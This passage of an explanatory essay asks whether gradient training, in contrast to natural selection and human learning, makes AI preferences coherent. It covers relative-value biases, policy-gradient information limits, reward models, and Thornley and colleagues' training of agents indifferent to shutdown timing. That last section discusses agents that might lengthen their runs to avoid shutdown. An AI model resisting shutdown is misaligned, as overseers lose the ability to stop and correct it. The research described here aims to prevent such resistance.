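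Loomes and colleagues ran their own repeated markets without a money pump. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank, but preference reversal persisted, even among the traders whose bids set the price. Mistakes should have cost these traders the most, so unpunished errors can't be the whole explanation. Loomes and colleagues also warn that some of the consistency in earlier experiments may be an illusion. In many auctions, the announced price is higher than a typical bid or lower than a typical asking price. People who drift towards the announced price will narrow the gap between buying and selling prices whether or not their preferences have changed.

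### Learning by comparison

In those markets, learning was sometimes too weak to remove an inconsistency, but it can also produce one. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) had 60 people learn by trial and error which abstract symbol was better in each of several fixed pairs. Some pairs involved winning money and others losing it, and the stakes were either €1 or 10 cents. The better symbol in each pair gave the good result 75% of the time, and the worse one 25%. Afterwards the experimenters mixed up the pairs and asked which symbol was worth more, without telling participants whether they were right.

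The table shows each symbol's average value and the value it would have for someone who recorded only whether each result was the better of the two possible ones.

| Symbol | Average result, in cents | Value relative to its pair |
|---|---|---|
| Better, winning €1 | +75 | 0.75 |
| Worse, winning €1 | +25 | 0.25 |
| Better, winning 10 cents | +7.5 | 0.75 |
| Worse, winning 10 cents | +2.5 | 0.25 |
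| Better, losing 10 cents | −2.5 | 0.75 |
| Worse, losing 10 cents | −7.5 | 0.25 |
| Better, losing €1 | −25 | 0.75 |
| Worse, losing €1 | −75 | 0.25 |

In the final test, participants chose the better 10-cent symbol in 71% of the comparisons that included it, and the worse €1 symbol in only 41%, although the €1 symbol was worth more than three times as much. They also preferred the 10-cent symbol when choosing directly between the two.

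A very cautious person might defend that choice, since a 75% chance of 10 cents is safer than a 25% chance of €1. But caution can't explain why participants also tended to prefer the better 10-cent loser (a 25% chance of losing 10 cents) to the worse 10-cent winner (a 25% chance of winning 10 cents). No one who wants money would rank the two that way if they knew what the symbols paid.

The model that best fitted people's behaviour gave about equal weight to absolute and relative values. With absolute values in euros, it values the 10-cent option that won more often at (0.075 + 0.75)/2, or about 0.41, and the €1 option that won less often at 0.25.

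Relative values are useful as long as the pairs stay the same. The two options that can win 10 cents differ by only 5 cents on average, while the two that can win €1 differ by 50 cents, so the better option is much harder to identify from the money alone when the stakes are small. Relative values make the difference equally clear in both pairs. Participants who relied on them more did better with the 10-cent pairs during training but worse in the final test.

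More learning also made the problem worse. Absolute values predicted people's choices better in the first half of a training session, and relative values did in the second half. In one of two experiments by Bavard and colleagues, participants saw on half the trials what the symbol they had rejected would have paid. Their average weight on relative values during training was 0.52, compared with 0.29 in the experiment without this information. People who better understood that the symbols came in fixed pairs also relied more on relative values.

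Later work has found the same pattern. In one experiment in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, participants chose correctly 73% of the time in training. But when they had to choose between the better options from losing pairs and the worse options from winning pairs, they were right only 40% of the time, worse than guessing. The paper proposes a different mechanism, in which people add an internal reward to the money, and both explanations fitted the choices adequately.

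Language models can also show this bias. *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) adapted a task from research on people, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payouts, and found relative value biases. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) also trained models on fixed pairs and tested them on new combinations. A model that learns only relative values will do well on the original pairs, but will reject a good option in a new pair if that option was originally paired with an even better one.

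In these experiments the models learned from results in their prompts while their weights stayed fixed, so the findings are about how a trained model uses feedback and do not directly show what gradient training does to its preferences. The models are also more than two years old. The bias might have come from imitating human writing, or be a natural shortcut for any learner that only ever chooses within fixed pairs.

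### How much of this applies to AI?

The human experiments suggest that fine-grained feedback removes inconsistencies that repeatedly cause the learner visible losses, but can create others when the learner later faces choices it did not practise. People who think AI training will do better have two main replies.

One reason is that people get little feedback on their decisions, and it comes slowly. Most people choose a pension or buy a house only a few times, and may never find out how the alternative would have turned out. Brains can connect an action to a delayed reward, but according to *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations*, the biological mechanism that keeps track of the delay is still unknown. AI developers can give a model far more practice at a decision than any person gets. Human failures in rare decisions are therefore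 weak evidence about a system that has made similar decisions thousands of times in training.

The other reply is that brains do not compute exact gradients. Backpropagation calculates how each parameter of a model contributed to an error, whereas the dopamine signal resembles a single number broadcast to many parts of the brain. Schultz and colleagues point out that an animal with only such a signal, and no way to tell what caused it to change, might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. They think realistic behaviour also requires richer signals.

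These replies work well for preference reversal and the endowment effect, where people may get too little feedback or feedback that is too vague. They are much less convincing for relative values. Participants in the relative-value experiments saw the result of every training choice immediately, and those who got more information relied on relative values more. More exact feedback would not have solved the problem, because no training result depended on comparing symbols from different pairs. If a comparison has no effect on the training score, even a perfectly computed gradient contains no correction for mistakes in it. An AI system that learns to choose within fixed sets of options could therefore choose almost perfectly in every set and still choose badly when a user offers it two options from different sets.

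## How precisely does gradient training correct a model, compared with natural selection?

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text and gets a correction for roughly every word. In the reinforcement learning that follows, it attempts tasks and often gets one score for an answer thousands of words long. Both stages use gradients to adjust each parameter individually, but a single score contains far less information about what the model did right or wrong than word-by-word corrections do.

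### A correction for every token

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes the error as −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The error is zero if the model was certain and correct, and it grows as p falls.

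Backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each parameter would have changed the error. Take a toy model with three parameters, a, b and c, that must complete "The capital of France is" with either "Paris" or "Lyon". It works in three steps:

- h = a × (1 if the text mentions France, otherwise 0) + c × (1 if it mentions food, otherwise 0)
- z = b × h
- p(Paris) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If a is 0.5, b is 2 and c is 0.8, then h is 0.5, z is 1 and the model gives Paris a probability of 73.1%. The error is 0.31.

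Backpropagation works backwards from the error. A small increase in z lowers the error at a rate of 1 − p, or 0.27. Increasing b raises z at a rate of h, which is 0.5, so the derivative for b is −0.27 × 0.5 = −0.13. Increasing a raises h at a rate of 1, and h raises z at a rate of b, which is 2, so the derivative for a is −0.54. The text doesn't mention food, so c had no effect on the answer and its derivative is zero. The program then subtracts a fraction (here a tenth) of each derivative from its parameter.

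| Parameter | Before | Derivative of the error | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | −0.54 | 0.554 |
| b | 2.0 | −0.13 | 2.013 |
| c | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The update raises the probability of "Paris" to 75.3%. It changes a the most, because a had the most influence on the answer, and does not change c. Natural selection has no equivalent way to adjust each gene according to its influence on a particular result.

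The calculation also takes relatively little compute. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman et al., Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) shows that, for one block of a model's parameters, working backwards takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the model forwards. Running the model and calculating a separate derivative for every parameter therefore takes roughly three times as much compute as running the model alone, even if it has a trillion parameters.

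Each token also provides a fair amount of information. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a model could learn at most about 16 bits from seeing the right token, which is the information needed to pick one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. He puts the figure at about 3 bits for most of pretraining, because the right token adds less information once the model can predict text fairly well.

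### One score for a whole attempt

Reinforcement learning trains a model on a judgement of its result instead of a known next token. RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a set-up in which the trainer samples prompts, has the model answer them, and gives each complete answer a single reward. For a maths problem, the reward might be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

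The trainer cannot run backpropagation through the reward itself, because a marking program is not part of the model. The usual solution is the policy gradient, which lecture slides from the University of Washington present in its basic form, called REINFORCE. For one attempt, the update is proportional to:

(R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

R is the reward and b is a baseline, such as the average reward for that problem. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the model gave to the token it chose at step t, given everything before it. ∇ stands for the list of derivatives, one for each parameter, and Σₜ adds them up over all the tokens in the attempt. The update makes every token in the attempt more likely if the attempt did better than the baseline, and less likely if it did worse.

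Suppose a model tries a problem 16 times and succeeds four times. The baseline is 0.25, so each successful attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. In a successful attempt of 10,000 tokens, every token gets the same +0.75, including those where the model pursued a wrong approach before recovering. A failed attempt may contain 9,900 tokens of sound reasoning and one mistake, but the update discourages all of it.

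In reinforcement learning, as in pretraining, backpropagation calculates exactly how each parameter contributed to the tokens the model wrote, but it doesn't identify which of those tokens led to success. Only averaging over many attempts can do that, as in natural selection. A choice that always helps is pushed in the same direction every time, while a choice that makes no difference is pushed up or down by luck. If each push is one unit, after 100 attempts the helpful choice has moved 100 units and the irrelevant one has typically moved about 10 in either direction.

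### How much can a model learn from one score?

Schulman's argument about information starts from the same formula. The sum of derivatives depends only on the model and its output, so what the trainer wants can affect the update only through the multiplier, R − b. If R − b can take only two values, each attempt provides at most one bit of information about what the trainer wants.

A pass-or-fail reward provides the most information, one bit per attempt, when the model succeeds about half the time. If the model succeeds in 10% of attempts, the average falls to 0.47 bits, and at 1% it is 0.08. If every attempt fails, the weight R − b (reward minus baseline) is zero for all of them and the model learns nothing. The policy gradient therefore can't reinforce a consistent choice that the model never makes in training. Natural selection has the same limitation, since it can't act on a trait that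 doesn't vary.

Thinking Machines Lab tested a consequence of this argument. If a model learns so little from reinforcement learning, training a small number of parameters should be enough. The lab used LoRA, a method that freezes the original model and trains a small add-on, on a model with 8 billion parameters. Training covered about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. An add-on with 3 million parameters did as well as training the whole model. The result fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because a small add-on might be enough for other reasons.

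Training on long tasks gives a model much less information per unit of computation. Ord assumes that the reasoning models of 2025 use at least 10,000 tokens per attempt, so they receive less than one bit per 10,000 tokens, compared with about 3 bits per token in pretraining. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, he thinks a million tokens per attempt is a reasonable guess.

Despite figures like these, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance within a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and sometimes produces strong gains in ten. The essay, which describes itself as speculative, suggests that reinforcement learning provides few bits but that all of them concern the task. Pretraining provides many more, but most are about things like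 the exact wording of a sentence, which hardly affects whether the model succeeds. In support, the essay cites a comparison with training a model to imitate its own successful attempts token by token, which gives a much denser signal but works less well than the policy gradient.

A few bits can also be enough to correct a model that is already capable of the right behaviour. Picking one of 1,024 existing strategies takes only 10 bits, while building a new one could take millions. A pretrained model that only sometimes compares options consistently may therefore need little reinforcement to settle on the consistent method. Reinforcement learning from outcomes is a poor way to create such a method if the model doesn't already have one.

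### How small a flaw can outcome rewards detect?

A coding model might sometimes rewrite a function, then decide it prefers the old version and change it back. Suppose this habit lowers its chance of finishing a task from 50% to 49.9%. Each attempt scores 1 or 0, so the standard deviation of the reward is about 0.5. If n attempts include the habit and n do not, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is √(2 × 0.5²/n). For the real difference of 0.001 to equal two standard errors, n must be 2 million.

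The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts at each question. Thinking Machines Lab puts the total at 5.3 million episodes. If the habit could arise in every episode and did so in half of them, the whole run would be just large enough to reveal it. If the habit could arise in only 1% of episodes and again did so in half of those, about 27,000 episodes would show it and as many would not. The smallest detectable drop, by the same standard, would then be 0.9 percentage points.

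The same calculation works for natural selection if we treat a human life as an episode and the number of surviving children as its score. If people average two children and family size varies at random, the standard deviation is about 1.4. Detecting a 0.1% disadvantage, or 0.002 children, then requires comparing 4 million people who have the flaw with 4 million who don't. A population of 10,000, split evenly between the two groups, would need 800 generations, or about 20,000 years. An outcome reward and a lifetime's reproduction are therefore about equally noisy for a flaw that lowers the reward by about 0.1 percentage points or the number of surviving children by about 0.1%. The main difference is that developers can run millions of episodes in weeks.

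Gradient training and natural selection can both act on a difference before it is statistically clear. Each update moves the model slightly in a direction that is right on average, and these movements add up, just as weak selection on many genes can shift a trait. Trainers can also reduce the noise by comparing attempts at the same question. On questions that the model answers correctly 90% of the time, the standard deviation falls to 0.3, and the number of episodes needed to detect the difference falls from 2 million to 720,000. One set of episodes can also provide evidence about many habits.

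Developers have probably run much larger training programmes since R1-Zero was released in January 2025, but the returns may be diminishing. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, Ord estimated from OpenAI's benchmark results that developers typically need 10,000 times more computation for reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computation when it answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, objected in its reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026), that the data on reinforcement learning are thin.

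### Scoring the steps

Trainers can also get more out of each episode, for example by scoring the steps as well as the result. A second model, trained to judge reasoning, might give the first 20 steps of a proof full marks and the 21st a low mark, so the update discourages the step with the mistake and keeps the rest. This solves much of the credit assignment problem unless the judge is wrong, in which case the model learns to write steps that the judge scores highly. DeepSeek's researchers struggled to make such scores work for the R1 models.

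In his Oxford AIGI essay, Ord notes that a reward giving partial credit for the final result could in theory carry 32 bits of information if stored as a 32-bit number. He doubts, however, that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

On-policy distillation gives a correction for every token. The model being trained, the student, generates an attempt, and a stronger model, the teacher, calculates the probability it would have given each of the student's tokens. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the training signal for that token is ln(0.05/0.5), or −2.3, and the student becomes less likely to generate it there. If both gave it 0.9, the signal is zero. Pretraining also corrects every token, but on text that people wrote, while distillation corrects the student in situations that its own output led to, including those that follow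 from its mistakes.

A student that undoes its own edits would therefore get a negative signal at the point where it starts to undo them, if the teacher would have left them in place. If the teacher has the same habit, distillation will teach the student to keep it. Precise correction makes a model more coherent only if the source of the correction is more coherent than the model.

### When mutation and selection follow the gradient

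Some researchers question whether gradient training and evolution differ in kind. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a very simple form of artificial evolution. A program adds a small random number to every parameter of a neural network. If the error does not increase, it keeps the mutated network. Otherwise it goes back to the old one, and in either case it then repeats the process.

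Whitelam and colleagues proved that randomly mutating a network and keeping only the mutations that reduce its loss is equivalent, as the mutations become very small, to gradient descent with random noise added. Half of all tiny mutations point downhill, and the program keeps only those. Their sideways components cancel on average, so the average movement is straight down the slope. If σ is the size of the mutations, the network moves downhill by an average of σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, per attempt.

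They checked the result by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. When they averaged 1,000 evolutionary runs of a network with 90 parameters, the parameters followed nearly the same paths as under gradient descent. The match also held for a deeper network with 7,489 parameters. Larger mutations weakened the match and eventually destroyed it.

But a single run wanders around the average of many runs. According to Whitelam and colleagues, the noise in each parameter has a variance of σ²/2 per attempt. In t attempts, a network with N parameters therefore typically wanders a distance of σ√(Nt/2) while moving 0.4σt downhill. If the slope stays the same, the downhill distance becomes the larger of the two after about πN attempts, which is around 280 for the small network, 24,000 for the deeper one, and 25 billion for a model with 8 billion parameters. Backpropagation finds the downhill direction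 with about as much computation as three forward passes, whatever the number of parameters.

This comparison may underrate evolution, because random changes do no harm in directions that don't affect the error. If only a few million directions matter for a task, as the experiments with small add-ons might suggest, the search is much easier for mutation. Whitelam and colleagues also cite earlier work in which evolutionary methods competed with gradient methods on hard reinforcement-learning problems. In such problems the gradient method also has to learn from noisy scores, so it loses part of its advantage.

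The result covers a single network that mutates repeatedly, without a population or sexual reproduction. Oly Sourbut, cited in *Genes did misalignment first*, has described conditions under which natural selection would be equivalent to gradient descent. They include a fixed measure of fitness, a genome made of continuous numbers, and tiny mutations that are equally likely in every direction. Real evolution meets none of these exactly. Fitness isn't fixed, for example, because a cautious forager's fitness depends on how cautious the other foragers are.

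Critics argue that this kind of equivalence shows very little. Any method that tries small changes and keeps the better ones will follow the local slope on average, because only the slope distinguishes one direction from another. The methods can still differ in speed, the distribution of their noise, and their behavior when steps are large. Defenders reply that these differences are minor, and that the shared tendency to follow the local slope is what makes lessons from evolution relevant to AI.

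The speed matters for incoherence because the claim under examination is about how finely each process can correct a flaw. The equivalence also leaves out a difference in what each process adjusts. Gradient training adjusts the parameters that produce a model's choices, while natural selection adjusts genes, which influence how a brain grows, and the brain then learns most of its habits from experience. Even if selection followed the fitness gradient perfectly, it could not directly change one bad habit in one adult.

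### A wider channel

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both argue that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, think the most important known difference between the two processes is the amount of information involved. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that natural selection could give our ancestors only a handful of bits of information per generation and had to fit everything into a genome of about 750 megabytes. Gradient descent computes a derivative for billions or trillions of parameters with each batch of text. They claim that it learns more from 1,000 batches than selection encodes in 1,000 generations.

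The older estimate of selection's limit is a handful of bits per generation, but Hledík and colleagues calculated a theoretical limit of 600 bits. At 3 bits per token, a pretraining batch of a million tokens offers up to 3 million bits, which is 5,000 times the higher limit.

Gradient training loses this advantage when it relies on outcome rewards. Each step of R1-Zero's training used 512 episodes and so provided at most 512 bits, slightly less than the theoretical limit for one human generation. The two figures measure somewhat different things, and both are upper limits that the real processes probably didn't reach. Still, they suggest that the advantage comes from pretraining and methods such as distillation, which provide more information per step. Reinforcement learning from outcomes resembles selection in providing little information per round, although it completes a round in minutes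 and starts from a model that has already learned a great deal.

### One ranking or many habits

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a narrow genome favours simple, general solutions. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, but genes could not encode a complete guide to when deception is safe, so selection produced people who really are friendly. Gradient descent can instil a huge number of separate conversational patterns, so a general solution is less necessary. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore don't conclude that a wider channel makes AI systems more coherent.

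Their "wild guess" is that a model such as Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, might be an enormous collection of fairly shallow patterns, though with a lot of overlap and coherence between them. They guess this partly because the model has 126 layers and performs only about 500 operations in sequence for each token. They add that models which reason at length before answering can get round this limit, and that the systems of 2025 already seemed less shallow.

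Their argument can be applied to preferences by counting bits. Storing a ranking of 10 options takes about 22 bits. Storing a separate answer for each of the 45 pairs takes 45 bits, and if those answers were random, the chance that they would form a consistent ranking would be about one in 10 million. With 100 options, the ranking takes 525 bits and the separate answers take 4,950. So a system with little storage has to use something like a ranking, which rules out cycles, while a system with plenty of storage can learn each comparison separately, with no guarantee that the answers will be consistent.

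However, even a very large model cannot store every comparison separately. A million options form about half a trillion pairs. Research cited by Thinking Machines Lab found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so one bit for each pair would fill a quarter of a trillion-parameter model. The training data would also cover only a tiny share of the pairs. The model must compare the rest in some general way, and gradient descent has some bias towards simple solutions, as *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges.

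Humans are evidence against the idea that a narrow channel produces coherence, because they have a small genome and are still incoherent. One possible explanation comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, in his answer to a question by CuriousApe11 (2023), *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*. He holds that evolution mostly designed an algorithm for learning within a lifetime, including its reward function. He contrasts this with the view of psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who consider such learning less important, and he places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to Pinker. If Byrnes is right, the narrow channel limits the brain's design, but the brain can still learn many separate habits. Gradient training is then better compared to a person's lifetime of learning, which can improve choices within familiar sets of options while making choices between those sets worse.

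Reinforcement learning may add to the patchwork, because it can strengthen only what a model already tries. Suppose that in 20% of attempts a model uses a rule of thumb that usually works, and in 0.1% it carefully compares all its options. The rule of thumb earns far more reward in total, even if the careful method succeeds more often, and may take over before the careful method can spread. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* also attributes the uneven abilities of current models to reinforcement learning, which provides a strong signal for the trained tasks and none for others. A coding model could therefore learn never to undo its own edits, but still keep reversing its decisions when planning a holiday.

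## Which kinds of incoherence does AI training penalise?

A training method can correct only the flaws that affect the score, however precise the correction is. Suppose a trainer gives a travel assistant three tasks about the same customer. The assistant recommends the coast over the mountains in the first, the mountains over a city in the second, and the city over the coast in the third. These recommendations form a cycle, but each task is an episode, an attempt that the trainer scores on its own. The update is therefore a sum of three corrections, none of which depends on whether the recommendations are consistent with each other.

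### Episodes scored one at a time

Whether the cycle lowers the assistant's score depends on where the scores come from. Suppose the customer would rate the coast 8, the mountains 6 and the city 3, and each task's score is the rating of the chosen holiday. The assistant loses five points by choosing the city over the coast, so training will discourage that choice, but because the customer rates the city lower, not because the choice conflicts with the other two. An assistant that consistently ranked the city first, the mountains second and the coast last would lose ten points over the same three tasks.

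Training rewards cyclic preferences if the scores come from raters whose own judgements form the same cycle. An assistant that reproduces the cycle gets full marks, while one with a consistent ranking must disagree with the raters at least once.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on small grids, and grouped the attempts. They note that the grouping makes no difference with an ordinary reward, equal to the value of the coin. They had to design a different reward to make an agent's score depend on the pattern of its choices across attempts.

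### Imitating people who disagree

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text by many authors with different preferences. For example, 40% of them might rank the coast first, the mountains second and the city third, while 20% might hold each of three other orders: mountains, city, coast; city, coast, mountains; and city, mountains, coast. Each author's preferences are consistent, but 60% prefer the coast to the mountains, 60% the mountains to the city, and 60% the city to the coast, so the majority's preferences form a cycle, as on the company board that Bales described.

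A model that predicts these authors well will give each majority answer a probability of 60%. Its average error, measured as −ln(p), is then 0.673 per question. To make its most probable answers consistent, it would have to reverse one of them, for example by giving the city only a 40% chance of being preferred to the coast, and its average error on that question would rise to 0.754. Pretraining therefore slightly penalises consistency in this case. The penalty disappears if earlier text shows which kind of author is writing, because the best prediction is then that author's own ranking.

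### Can a next-word predictor be consistent?

*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, uses the same percentages to argue that no language model, however large, can be fully consistent. An agent picks the action with the highest expected value, whereas a language model picks words according to how likely they are to come next. If a model with these 60% probabilities always gives the most likely answer, its answers will form a cycle every time, and a trader can run a money pump on it. If it samples its answers at random, three separate answers will form a cycle about 28% of the time, though much of that is run-to-run variation.

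Goldstein makes a similar argument about probabilities. Say a model has three hypotheses about an election that the Greens or the Liberals might win, but not both.

| Weight the model gives the hypothesis | Greens win | Liberals win | One of the two wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

A model that answers each question with the figure it considers most likely will give the Greens a 30% chance of winning and the Liberals 40%. It will give only a 30% chance that either party wins, because two of its three hypotheses agree on that figure and together outweigh the third. A bookmaker can sell the model a bet that pays $100 if the Greens win for $30 and one on the Liberals for $40, then buy from it a $100 bet on either party for $30. The model loses $40 whoever wins, because the payouts cancel. A person with the same hypotheses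 would average them, giving the Greens 21%, the Liberals 25% and either party 46%, which is the sum of the first two.

The argument works only if the model's probabilities stay spread over several answers. Goldstein thinks they will, because human text contains disagreement and training includes a term that penalises extreme predictions. In a footnote, he says later training on human feedback is irrelevant because the model still chooses words by their probabilities.

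Later training changes which probabilities are best, so that dismissal is too quick. A model trained to predict text does best when its probabilities match the share of authors who give each answer, but a model trained on rewards does best by always giving the higher-scoring answer, even if the margin is small. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, picked the highest-payoff option in all 1,000 test questions after fine-tuning with an ordinary reward.

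Reasoning in writing also helps, because once a model has written "0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 =", even a pure predictor should be nearly certain that 21 comes next. Goldstein's example works only if the model states its best guess without doing the sum.

But a model can be certain without being coherent. If training pushed each of the 60% answers to 100%, the model would follow the holiday cycle every time. Training can remove the cycle only if the rewards rank the options in a consistent order.

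### One number for each answer

Preference training usually supplies a ranking. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a number. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns these numbers into a predicted chance that raters will prefer answer i to answer j:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the rewards for the two answers. A ranking by reward cannot contain a cycle, so if the raters' choices form one (they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A), the reward model's ranking must disagree with some of those choices. In this example, raters have compared three drafts of a letter, each pair equally often.

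| Comparison | Raters | Best-fitting reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 80% | 63% |
| B beats C | 60% | 43% |
| C beats A | 60% | 43% |

The best fit gives A a reward of 0.27, C a reward of 0 and B a reward of −0.27. This ranks the drafts by how often they win overall, but reverses the majority preference among raters in two of the three comparisons. If all three majorities were 60%, each draft would win half of its comparisons, and the reward model would score them equally. A cycle in the ratings therefore becomes either a ranking or a tie, which pushes the language model towards transitivity.

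How far the language model moves depends on the strength of the training. Trainers often add a penalty, of strength β, for departing from the original model. The best odds of one answer over another are then the original odds multiplied by e^(difference in reward/β). The next table applies this to the holiday cycle, with rewards of 2 for the coast, 1 for the mountains and 0 for the city.

| Choice | Before training | Weak penalty (β = 1) | Strong penalty (β = 10) |
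|---|---|---|---|
| Coast over mountains | 60% | 80% | 62% |
| Mountains over city | 60% | 80% | 62% |
| Coast over city | 40% | 83% | 45% |

The cycle disappears with the weak penalty but remains with the strong one, because there the model still tends to choose the city over the coast.

This calculation assumes that "the coast" earns the same reward in all three questions. But reward models score an answer together with its prompt, so "the coast" could earn 2 in reply to one question and −1 in reply to another. Preference training pushes a model towards a ranking of the possible answers to each prompt, but it can leave a cycle across prompts.

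Some methods do without the single number. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to predict the winner of each pair directly, so it can represent a cycle. It then looks for a way of answering that no alternative beats more than half the time. For the three letters, that means giving draft C 60% of the time and A and B 20% each, whereas a Bradley–Terry reward favours A. The cycle in the ratings becomes random variation between answers. This may be an advantage if the raters care about different things, since a mixture doesn't have to go against the majority in two comparisons out of three.

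### Coherent minds or coherent tasks?

A cycle inside one episode, such as a coding agent repeatedly undoing and redoing its own work, is easier to penalise because it can lower that episode's score. Such flaws do more damage on longer tasks. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of abandoning its plan for good at each decision, it will finish 98% of tasks that take 20 decisions, but only about 14% of those that take 2,000. So a flaw that would barely affect the outcome reward on short tasks could lower it substantially on long ones.

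AI safety researchers disagree about how far this pressure extends. Sceptics doubt that the push for capable AI will produce coherent AI, by which they mostly mean AI without conflicting drives. They point out that people who want to become more effective take courses, earn money and befriend the powerful. People who want to resolve their inner conflicts do different things, such as reflecting for a long time on what they really want, and some of them accomplish little else. An agent with limited resources has to divide them between learning about the world and resolving its own conflicts. Resolving those conflicts is also hard, because both people and language models pick up a tangle of habits from others long before they can reflect on them.

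The main reply is that tasks require coherence, whatever minds are like. Any process that completes a long and varied job must direct many actions toward the same end, and the longer the job, the more the process resembles an agent pursuing a goal. Developers are deliberately training AIs for longer jobs. A mind with conflicting desires can work this way for a while, as when a chess player spends hours pursuing checkmate.

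Sceptics can accept most of this. If the demand for coherence comes from the task, a particular run of the model has to be coherent, but the same weights may produce quite different priorities in other runs. Goldstein reaches a similar position from his own argument. He grants that a model can stay consistent with earlier answers that it can read, so each conversation might create its own coherent agent. A model that has chosen A over B and B over C can stick to A over C, even though it would have chosen C in a fresh conversation.

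People still disagree about whether coherence spreads from single runs to the model as a whole. Those who expect it to spread argue that habits that undo each other's work would achieve more if they were coordinated, and that habits with long-term aims should gradually bring the others into line with those aims. Sceptics answer that a model's data and environment shape it more than its existing habits do, and that an environment may well reward short-term habits or penalise single-mindedness.

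Scoring each run separately supports the sceptics' case, because a model's score in one run doesn't depend on whether it has the same priorities in another. That could change if developers build systems that keep learning across many tasks, since more of a system's behaviour would then affect the same results.

Tasks also require only some kinds of coherence. An agent that manages money must resist strangers who try to talk it into emptying the account, so training on realistic tasks should penalise giving in. But ordinary tasks don't require an agent to conceal a fact from someone who can question it in thousands of different ways, so a model may become much more capable without getting any better at keeping its answers consistent under such questioning.

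### Scoring consistency itself

Developers can also penalise inconsistency between prompts directly. In consistency training, a developer changes a question in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, such as by rewording it or adding that the user suspects the answer is B. The developer then trains the model to answer as it did before the change. The score therefore depends on whether the two answers match, which scoring each answer separately doesn't measure.

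Consistency training should make a model less sensitive to whatever the developer chose to vary, but it may not remove cycles in the model's preferences. A model could prefer the coast to the mountains, the mountains to the city and the city to the coast, however the questions were worded, and still get a perfect score. To penalise the cycle, the developer would need a score that compares the answers to all three questions. Covering every such set would be a large task, since 100 options form 4,950 pairs but 161,700 triples. Consistency training also copies the model's original answer, so if that answer was wrong, the model learns to repeat the error consistently.

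### Rewarding a gap in preferences

A score that covers several episodes can also reward a departure from the four axioms. Thornley and colleagues designed such a score to train agents with incomplete preferences about when they are shut down. They count an agent as preferring X to Y if it always chooses X, and as lacking a preference if it chooses between them at random. The agent should have preferences between runs of the same length, so that it does its work well, but none between runs of different lengths. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the goal as an agent that picks randomly among the available lengths, with no tendency to make its run longer or shorter.

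In their main example, a run on the grid ends after four moves, or after eight if the agent steps on a button. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one, so an ordinary reward favours pressing the button every time. The new reward first divides the value of a coin by the most that the agent could have collected in a run of that length. The best short run and the best long run then both count as 1. It multiplies the result by:

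λ^(a − (i − 1)/k)

λ is between 0 and 1, such as 0.9, and i is the current attempt's position in its group. a is the number of earlier attempts in the group with the same length as the current one, and k is the number of lengths available.

With two lengths, the multiplier for the first attempt is 1. If the agent repeats that length on its second attempt, the multiplier falls to 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95. If it switches, the multiplier rises to 0.9^(−0.5), or about 1.05. After nine long runs in a row, the multiplier would be 0.62 for another long run and 1.61 for a short one.

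An agent that remembered its earlier choices could alternate between lengths. But the trainers hide those choices from it, so the best it can do is choose the length at random and then collect the best coin for that length. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy with the highest expected reward does this. Their simple agents learned to behave this way, and in the version of their paper published in December 2025, they report that learning to collect coins effectively took few more attempts than ordinary training did.

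Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on many grids instead of one, then tested them on 200 unfamiliar grids. They measured usefulness as the share of the available coin value that an agent collected, given the length of its run. Agents trained with the new reward scored 0.74 with both training algorithms, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for ordinary agents. They also scored about 0.75 for randomness, on a scale where 1 means an even split between short and long runs. This is equivalent to choosing one length 79% of the time. Ordinary agents scored zero for randomness. The ordinary agents did better on the grids they had trained on, and Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice kept the others from overfitting.

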